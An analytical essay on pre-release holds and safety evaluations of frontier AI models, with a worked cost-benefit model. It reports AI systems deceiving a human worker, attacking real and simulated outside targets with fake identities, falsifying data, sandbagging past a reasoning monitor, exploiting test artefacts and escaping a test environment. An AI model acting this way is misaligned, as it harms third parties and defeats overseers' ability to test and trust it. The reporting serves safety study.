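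OpenAI has since distanced itself from the hold. Its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the "outsized caution" it applied to GPT-2 to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly. He said that none of the caution rested on expecting a jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one, which is the approach it now recommends. Brundage feared that the new account would lead to a standard where staff need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they can delay anything.

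The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. They discuss fake news and spam, and do not mention a sudden jump. They do support OpenAI's later account that the hold was partly practice. The February announcement described the hold as a possible early case of safety concerns that OpenAI expected to grow. The danger turned out to be small, but OpenAI did not know that in February, so that alone does not make the hold a mistake. The better criticism is that OpenAI could have learned much of the same in less than nine months.

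### The first Claude

The hold on the first Claude model is much less well documented. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published that March as the company began to offer Claude more widely, covers it in two sentences. Anthropic had trained the first version in spring 2022 and put safety research ahead of public deployment. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Perrigo, in the TIME profile *Inside Anthropic*, says training ended in the summer of 2022.

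In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the company had delayed the release by "roughly six months" because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and did not want to start a race. The host had just asked for examples that would answer a cynic who thought Anthropic's mission was marketing, so Amodei had a reason to present the decision well. But his explanation fits the 2023 account, because a company trying to avoid a race would wait until its model no longer stood out.

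The dates fit less neatly, because the time from spring 2022 to Claude's launch in March 2023 is closer to a year than to six months. Amodei may have been counting from when Anthropic could have had a product ready.

Amodei's two reasons call for different kinds of hold. Testing can reduce doubt about a model's safety, and the months of research may have done so, although Anthropic has not said which findings, if any, made it comfortable releasing Claude. No test of Claude could show whether launching it would start a race. Holding Claude back could help prevent one only as long as everyone else waited too. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the race began before Anthropic had released Claude.

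Nobody has put a figure on what the delay cost Anthropic. Amodei told the Council that it had "real commercial consequences" and that Anthropic could "arguably" have taken the opportunity that ChatGPT did. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he called the decision "very commercially expensive" that year. Both statements are plausible, but they assume that a company of roughly 50 people could have turned its model into a product as popular as ChatGPT. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion by early 2025, so the delay did not ruin the company, though it may have lost a very valuable lead.

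### GPT-4: seven months of testing and repair

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In the months between, it both tested and changed the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and the accompanying system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, describe attacks on successive versions by more than 50 outside experts in fields including cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. When the experts got the model to give instructions for making dangerous chemicals, for example, OpenAI collected new training data to teach it to refuse such requests. OpenAI also trained the model with an automated grader that rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

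OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It followed OpenAI's policy on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm 29 per cent more often. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out abusive language, it produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5.

These figures compare two different models, so they do not isolate the effect of the hold. The system card gives a closer comparison, with answers from an early version of GPT-4 beside those from the launch version. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version listed methods and the launch version declined. Examples like this show that the work changed the model, but they do not measure the overall change.

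The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown on its own. Its testers let the model run code, plan in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. In one exercise, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers concluded that the versions they saw were ineffective at replicating autonomously. But this result covered only earlier versions, tested with limited elicitation because the testers could not fine-tune the model. They never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and had other improvements relevant to the task.

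OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between labs. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that effect. OpenAI launched the model in March, when ChatGPT had been out for over three months, so much of the competition the forecasters had in mind was already under way.

OpenAI probably lost less by holding GPT-4 than Anthropic did by delaying the first Claude, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT during the hold with a model from the GPT-3.5 series. The hold was also incomplete. Microsoft had opened its Bing chatbot to a waiting list in February, and on the day GPT-4 launched it confirmed that the chatbot was already running on GPT-4. Some of the chatbot's first users had elicited hostile and manipulative replies from it.

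Much about GPT-4 was still unknown after seven months. A week after the launch, Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what GPT-4 could do. Simon Willison quotes the comment in *4 items tagged “jackclark”*.

### One week, one question

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then days from release, might help someone make a biological weapon. Bloomberg Businessweek reported the warning in a profile that also ran as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025).

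Anthropic's safety framework at the time sorted models into levels. A model at level 2 might describe how to build such a weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a search engine would. A model at level 3 could significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge to build one. Every model Anthropic had released was at level 2 or below. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached level 3, the company would have had to strengthen its safeguards before releasing it. Until those safeguards were ready, it would have had to weaken the model, block some answers or withhold the model. The staff therefore had to settle only whether the model had reached level 3, and they knew what would follow from either answer.

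Anthropic's red team was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, and started work in a hotel room with specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The team offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take longer, saying that people who hadn't slept would do the job badly. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was below level 3, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful". At the time, rivals were rushing out models and Anthropic was closing a multibillion-dollar investment round.

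In the previous section's invented example, one week of testing was not worth the delay. Before Anthropic's week of testing, however, someone had already warned of a specific danger. If such a warning raised the chance of a hazard in the example from 5 to 9 per cent, the same week would be worth about 0.88, more than three times the loss from the delay. Testers should also be more likely to find a danger if they concentrate on it than if they spend the same time on a general search.

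Anthropic could get an answer in a week because it had defined level 3 in advance and had people ready to test for it. The answer applied only to that model and that danger, and it was soon out of date. Amodei said in March that Anthropic's models were approaching level 3. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

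## What later testing found that earlier testing missed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be able to do more than one Anthropic team got it to do in a week of work. Recent results give some idea of how much testers miss and which of those misses a longer delay before release could have prevented.

### How the same model comes to do more

Davidson and colleagues described "post-training enhancements" in a 2023 study as techniques that improve a model without the expense of training a new one. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a practice server. If they only ask for instructions, the model may refuse or give a plausible plan that contains a mistake. A better prompt might explain that the exercise is authorised and ask the model to check its plan. With tools, the model can run commands and read the error message that its mistake produces. Agent software lets it continue for hours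 by feeding each result back to it, summarising its progress when the record gets too long, and dividing the job among several copies. Testers can also fine-tune the model so that it stops refusing or gets practice at similar tasks. They can also give it more computing time, so that it can work through a long series of steps and start again if an approach fails.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, observed in 2024 that models which fail a task without tools or agent software often succeed with them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a claim about a model's ability is a claim about a testing configuration unless it explains how the ability was elicited.

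Fine-tuning matters partly because safety training can hide what a model knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a 60-question test of the practical know-how needed to produce a biological threat. Astra scored 63 per cent, well below OpenAI's warning level of 80 per cent. But it had refused to answer many questions fully, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90 per cent. The true figure is somewhere between the two and could fall on either side of the warning level, so OpenAI took the cautious reading.

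Time and agent software can change a result just as much. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, with the help of up to 64 subagents. Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. The build it attacked turned out to lack some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

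Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra, using its own methods. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two teams used different targets, so elicitation may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, if OpenAI had relied only on Irregular's result, it might have placed Astra below its Critical threshold.

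### What more computing time reveals

Computing time is the easiest of these methods to study, because testers can vary it without changing anything else. They usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Much of the evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models.

At AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They allowed budgets between ten and a thousand times larger than testers typically use, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. In mathematics, expert knowledge and work at a computer's command line, scores continued to rise well beyond the usual budgets. The Decoder reports some of the sizes that AISI found:

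| Tasks | Token budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | From 1 million to 10 million | Success rate up about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | Up to 5 million | Success rate up about 22% |
| Cybersecurity | Above 10 million | About 8% of tasks solved only at this level |

A small token budget hurts performance most on the longest tasks, because the model runs out of tokens before it can finish them. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. According to AISI, no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Lyptus Research found a similarly large effect on the "time horizon" of GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can manage, measured in hours of human work. The Decoder reports that the horizon for cyberattacks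 rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

There is also no obvious budget at which to stop testing. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose by about the same amount each time the token budget was multiplied by a fixed factor, and it had not levelled off at the largest budget. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million therefore helps about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million, but needs ten times as many additional tokens.

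These measurements can also overstate what an attacker would achieve. In the cybersecurity tests and half the others, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but someone trying to make a pathogen gets no such quick, reliable signal. Models also sometimes do well because they have seen similar problems before. OpenAI thought this might have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known browser flaws.

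Newer models make better use of large budgets, and this finding matters most for how long to hold a release. If a lab runs the same test with the same budget on each new model, the test will tend to miss more each time.

### Finding a tendency

Testers also want to know what a model will do without being asked, and they can miss such a tendency even when they know the model has the ability. A single success shows that a model has an ability, but after seeing one instance of misconduct, the lab still has to find out how often it happens and in what circumstances.

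Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. In a simulated research task that Apollo gave to Astra before release, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs, it would have had about a 16 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have needed roughly 1,760 runs.

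More tests do not help if nobody has thought of the right situation to test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a tendency that was discovered by accident in late July 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, in 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents went beyond the exercise and took action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

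AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so the test conditions differed from ordinary use. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that earlier models had needed that instruction. Its security staff discovered the problem only when they noticed unusual data leaving the system.

Both of Sol's actions occurred in the same run, out of 35. If one in 35 is the true rate, another 35 runs would include no such actions about 36 per cent of the time. OpenAI could therefore have run the same exercise before launching GPT-5.6 and still have missed the problem.

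### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated attacks

AISI turned the incident into a new test and ran it on Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole setting, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. It again switched off OpenAI's filters to see what the model would attempt without them.

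In many runs, Astra attacked simulated software projects unrelated to the exercise. It wrote malicious code and created false identities to get the code accepted. In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs and that GPT-5.5, on a smaller set of tests, never did. Astra often asked for permission first but received only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as consent.

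When AISI told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds, the number of full attacks in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke them fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The overall rate in the system card was lower, at 60 of 499 runs, and fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Because the rates depend so much on the scenario and the wording, none of these figures is an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone while working for a customer.

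AISI ran the test before OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI included the main findings in the system card on launch day. AISI published its report on 28 September, 25 days after the release, but a longer hold wasn't needed to find the result. OpenAI knew about the tendency and released the model with filters and monitoring in place.

Astra had looked safer than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. At the launch, OpenAI reported that in a test it designed after the Hugging Face incident, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed about 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitors flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Astra was the more dangerous model by AISI's measures, but both sets of results can be right because the tests put the models in different situations. A lab with only OpenAI's kind of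 evidence would have missed what AISI found. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

The main doubt about AISI's result is whether Astra believed that its victims were real. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation, and it sometimes spotted genuine inaccuracies. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nobody can be hurt, the result is much less worrying. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting. AISI was already running follow-up experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card, and in late September it still listed the question as the main limit of its evidence, so delaying the launch by those 25 days would apparently not have settled it.

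It is hard to tell from outside whether a worse result would have stopped the release or only led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

### Mistakes in the tests themselves

Labs also miss things because they make mistakes. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected partners. In the model's system card, published on 7 April, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that oversights it discovered late had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. An underestimate could have been serious because Mythos Preview scored far higher on many benchmarks than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

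Other testers have had similar trouble. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. In some of AISI's runs in July, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without going out of bounds. Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI retired a protein-design test partly because some versions of the model had used a label left in the test environment to infer how many answers were correct.

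Testers may also evaluate a version that is out of date by launch. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. The first round of testing could not have shown this, however well AISI did it.

A short delay suits problems like these because a second team can rerun the important tests on the final version and read a sample of the transcripts without any new technique. If there are errors, a few days of checking may raise the sensitivity of the whole evaluation more than several more weeks of attacks would.

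### How long outside testers get

METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks, from 10 July 2025 until OpenAI released it on 7 August. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a similar period, 20 business days, as a guide. Press reports have described much shorter periods, sometimes only a few days.

Testing windows have remained short even for Astra, a model that OpenAI considered critically dangerous in one field. Apollo had three days to test it, and had both high-volume access and a view of the model's reasoning for only two of them. In 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at a higher one, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Given this awareness and the short window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it had measured were not substantial evidence either way. AISI also examined how easily people could monitor Astra,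 but did not have time to finish the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

Outside testers need more time to invent new situations, build them and make sense of what the model did, but not necessarily to do more runs, since Apollo managed tens of thousands in its three days. AISI discovered the July incident on 28 July and had results from a new test by 3 September, a little over five weeks later. A tester with three days can only use tests that already exist. Labs could partly solve this by giving outside testers early versions of the model during training, as long as the testers can then repeat the important tests on the final model.

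### What a weak test is worth

Nobody has measured the sensitivity of a whole pre-release evaluation, and it cannot be inferred from the figures above. A small budget that hides 8 per cent of cyber tasks could hide a much larger share of hazardous models if the danger is in the longest and hardest tasks. The worked example is therefore worth repeating with a test much weaker than the lab supposed.

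The value of the test was psL − (1 − p)fB. With a sensitivity of 0.3 instead of 0.8, and everything else unchanged, it is

0.05 × 0.3 × 100 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.50 − 0.95 = 0.55

If the lab loses 0.25 for each week of delay, it should wait at most about two weeks for such a test, compared with the earlier figure of 12 weeks. If the test takes eight weeks, the lab would be better off by 1.45 if it released the model immediately.

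| Sensitivity | Value of the test | Longest worthwhile wait | Chance of a hazard after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 weeks | 4.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 2.2 weeks | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 6.2 weeks | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 3.05 | 12.2 weeks | 1.2% |

The last column shows how a lab can mislead itself by overestimating a weak test. A lab that thinks the sensitivity is 0.8 will take a pass to mean that the risk has fallen from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the sensitivity is really 0.3, the risk has fallen only to about 4 per cent.

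Running a weak test for longer may not help either. In the earlier version of the example where the lab could stop after any week, sensitivity rose towards a ceiling of 0.9, and the best hold was six weeks. If the ceiling is 0.3 and the rest of the curve has the same shape, no hold is better than releasing immediately. The test would need about four weeks before it caught enough hazards to outweigh its false alarms. By then the delay would have subtracted 1.0, and the test can never add more than 0.55.

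Better elicitation, by contrast, becomes very valuable. In this example, every additional 0.1 of sensitivity is worth $500 million, as much as two weeks of delay, and raising sensitivity from 0.3 to 0.8 is worth $2.5 billion. Stronger elicitation might also produce more false alarms, for instance by revealing abilities that no real user would take the trouble to bring out. But even if the false-alarm rate doubled to 0.2, the lab would still gain about $1.55 billion. So a lab with a month available and doubts about its tests should probably spend the month improving them, using larger budgets, a version of the model that does not refuse, and people who are good at building agent software.

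This supports releasing models quickly when tests are poor only if the 5 per cent estimate is sound. A lab usually bases such an estimate partly on tests it has already run. Suppose it first put the chance of a hazard at 19 per cent, then lowered that to 5 per cent because the model passed a test the lab believed had a sensitivity of 0.8. If the sensitivity was only 0.3, the lab should have lowered its estimate only to about 16 per cent. That is above the 9 per cent at which release stops being worthwhile, so the lab should not release the model on the evidence it has. Passing another equally weak test would not change that, even if the two tests' errors were independent. A test with a true sensitivity of 0.8 could change it, and would be worth about 4.5 before the cost of delay.

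A lab that discovers its tests are weak has to reassess its whole estimate of the risk. If it still has independent reasons to think the risk is low, it should release the model sooner. If its confidence came mostly from the weak tests, it should hold the model while it develops better tests or adds safeguards. It cannot justify holding the model for another month just to keep running the same tests.

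A model may score poorly on a test because it is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100 per cent for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model did this without being told to. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment does not suggest that it had sandbagged its real evaluations, but extra weeks of the same tests would do little to rule that out.

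### What no reasonable hold would find

A lab that spends enough on computing and skilled staff can close part of the elicitation gap with existing methods. Closing the rest depends on techniques not yet invented. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a technique discovered after a model's wide release may show that its safeguards were insufficient. The paper suggests judging elicitation by what a motivated bad actor would do, but acknowledges that a model's performance can always be improved, so there is no clear point at which testers have done enough.

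Waiting for those techniques can lose more than they are worth, and a lab deciding on a hold cannot know whether the next useful test is three months or three years away. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 1 December, describes a new range called Zero Energy. It represents a company network that security specialists had reviewed and in which AISI had planted no weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke through this network almost 13 weeks after the model's release. In the worked example, a hold of that length would lose about 3.2, more than the 3.05 that the good test was worth. OpenAI had already classed Astra as Critical, so the new range confirmed a danger that the company was guarding against.

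Delaying a release can also delay the discoveries the lab is waiting for, because much of the work on prompts and agent software happens after release, when thousands of developers try to get more out of a model for their own purposes. Until then, the lab has to rely on its own staff, a few partners and techniques people develop on other models.

A lab can leave a margin for some of what its tests may have missed. It can plot performance against computing time and set its safeguards for the level that the curve will reach with ten or a hundred times the budget it tested. It can also act while still in doubt, as OpenAI did in August when it tightened its security before establishing that Astra was Critical. After releasing a hosted model, the lab can pay people to test the model again whenever a better tool appears, and decide beforehand which results would make it restrict access. These measures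 cost money, but the lab can take them without delaying the release.

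## Open weights: a release that cannot be withdrawn

A lab that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these later precautions, and the loss is permanent, as AISI points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. People who have the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Before an open release, the lab therefore has to judge what people may do with the model years later, when they have techniques that do not exist yet.

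### The delay to gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. ActuIA reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan on 31 March and then postponed the release twice. The first delay, in June, was for a technical reason. Altman wanted more time because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*.

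OpenAI delayed the release a second time in July, days before the planned launch. Altman said that the company needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and did not know how long this would take. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, as saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later.

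OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. The safety delay had lasted about three weeks. OpenAI must have done at least some of its testing in that time, since it compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released just as Altman announced the delay. But the nonprofit SecureBio had finished helping with the biology tests before Kimi K2 came out, so OpenAI must have started the study before it decided to wait.

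### Testing what an attacker could make

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open models had usually measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would retrain it. The OpenAI team therefore took a nearly finished copy of the larger model and tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training systems and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

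The team first trained the copy to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with a command line.

Four internal biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in written procedures, and the stages of making a biological weapon. For one test, scientists wrote out procedures from their own laboratory work that nobody could find online, then asked what had gone wrong when someone made an error. SecureBio and OpenAI jointly ran four more tests. For cybersecurity, the team used hacking puzzles from professional competitions and five simulated networks.

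| Retrained gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, a closed model | One point better on one internal test and worse on three; about equal on SecureBio's | Level or worse |
| Other open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

OpenAI had already judged o3 below the "High" level of its safety framework, so the retrained gpt-oss seemed to be below that level too.

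The cybersecurity result is the more reassuring of the two. No model got through any of the simulated networks without hints, and most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches, rather than from hacking itself. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them, and that many attempts would be hard to make unnoticed on a live system.

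There was less room for error in biology. OpenAI had just begun to treat ChatGPT Agent, a newer hosted system, as High in biology, so its hosted models had already reached the level that gpt-oss had to stay below. An attacker might also get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple agent software, and that someone could add back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. But the model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at this weakness.

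The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look riskier than it was, because OpenAI did not retrain its competitors' models in the same way. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss when gpt-oss had no browser.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even this retraining did not bring the model to High. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to" the decision to release. The study was valuable because a worse result could have stopped the release. METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside but did not assess whether OpenAI was right to publish the weights.

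### What it is worth to be able to withdraw a model

The worked example can quantify the difference between hosted models and open weights. So far it has assumed that a hazardous model causes its full loss of 100 once released. Suppose instead that the lab hosts the model, releases it on the first day, runs the eight-week test while customers use it, and withdraws it if the test flags it. By then 30 per cent of the harm has happened (r = 0.3).

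Testing before release and testing afterwards differ only for the hazardous models that the test flags. If the lab tests first, it avoids all of their harm. If it tests afterwards, it avoids 70 per cent. Testing first therefore adds only

psrL = 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.2

With a delay cost of 0.25 a week, that is worth a hold of about five weeks. If the lab publishes the weights, it cannot act on a later flag, so testing first adds the full 3.05 and is worth a hold of about 12 weeks. The eight-week test falls between these limits:

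| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once, test afterwards | 6.35 | 4.50 |
| Test for eight weeks, then release | 5.55 | 5.55 |

With the same model and the same test, a lab should release at once if it hosts the model and wait if it publishes the weights. The table probably understates the difference because it uses the same L for both, even though an open model has no filters or monitoring to limit the harm.

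The lab should also run the eight-week test before releasing the hosted model if more than half of the harm would happen before the lab withdrew it. Withdrawing the model could limit a fraud campaign that builds up over months, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who had already copied a recipe for a pathogen.

On these numbers, a three-week delay like the one for gpt-oss would mean a loss of 0.75. It would be worthwhile if the extra tests caught a little over a third of hazardous models. OpenAI launched a red-teaming challenge when it released gpt-oss, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anything the challenge uncovered could improve later models, but OpenAI could no longer recall gpt-oss.

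### How far a lab can take back a hosted model

Withdrawing a hosted model stops further misuse only if nobody else has a copy. Someone might steal the weights, but that could also happen during a hold, since the lab still keeps the model on its servers. The risk of theft is therefore a stronger argument for better security than for a longer hold.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights, by asking it large numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic had earlier made public accusations involving about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Forkast. If the accusation about Fable is true, some of a hosted model's abilities are now in weights that anyone can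 download, and switching Fable off would not remove them.

A hold prevents this kind of copying because outsiders cannot query an unreleased model. Suppose copying has a one-in-ten chance of making a withdrawal useless, so that all of the harm happens anyway. The average share of harm that the lab fails to prevent then rises from 0.30 to 0.37, and the longest worthwhile hold rises from about five weeks to about six, which is still only half the figure for open weights.

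The copy may also be much worse than the original at the dangerous task. US and British government testers scored Kimi K3 at 32.2 per cent on turning known software flaws into attacks, while leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its twelve days

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was much better at hacking. The company began selling access to it on 23 October 2026. In the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI promised the full weights by 4 November, and it released them that day. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that, on a general index of ability, the model matched a score that a public closed model had first reached only 64 days earlier.

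Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training, and removed both from the version it planned to publish.

Moonshot then compared the published version with one trained on the full material. Each had three attempts to build a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained on the full material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the published version solved 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the material therefore undid only about a sixth of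 the improvement since K3.

OpenAI had found something similar with gpt-oss. It had roughly halved the biology-related text in the training data, and the model did no worse in biology than a comparable one trained on all of that text. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, a US lab that publishes open models, is more hopeful about removing such data. Much dangerous biology depends on specific findings that a model learns from particular documents, so a lab may be able to leave those documents out. But Thinking Machines also recognises that a capable model might work out what it was never shown. Hacking looks like a harder case, because it draws heavily on ordinary programming.

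Moonshot must have removed the material before 23 October, since it published the comparison at launch. It may still have used the next twelve days for other tests, and there was a precedent. The British and American testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released K3's weights. On 7 August, eleven days after that release, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that K3 had broken out of a cyber-testing environment, which the assessment had not uncovered.

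With K3.1 Pro, however, the gap looks mainly commercial. Moonshot charged for the model from the first day, while nobody else could offer it, and set a deadline in advance for releasing the weights. Maier mentions no test result that would have changed that deadline. Outsiders could send questions to the hosted version, but without the weights they could not retrain it as an attacker would. Moonshot may have run private checks that it has not described, but they had no value for the decision if they could not have stopped the release.

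A gap of this kind could hold back an open model while losing little of its benefit. Suppose that four-fifths of the weekly benefit reaches people through the hosted version, so that withholding only the weights loses 0.05 a week. A lab that hosts the model during the eight-week test, and publishes the weights only after a pass, can expect 6.35 − 0.40 = 5.95, compared with 5.55 from testing before any release and 4.50 from publishing at once. Thinking Machines recommends a longer series of steps. A lab would start with a small group of users, then open the hosted model to everyone under monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. Between those steps, selected researchers could retrain the model on the lab's own servers, where the lab can watch what they do and revoke their access.

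### When similar weights are already public

The marginal risk of an open release is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models. Moonshot relied on this idea to defend K3.1 Pro. The company said it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). It also said that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

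That comparison is weaker than one with other open models, because anyone misusing a closed model usually has to get past its filters and monitoring. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent of the same hacking tasks, so an attacker looking for a free model would have had little reason to wait for Moonshot's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that another open model, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Attackers would have had that ability whether or not Moonshot released its model.

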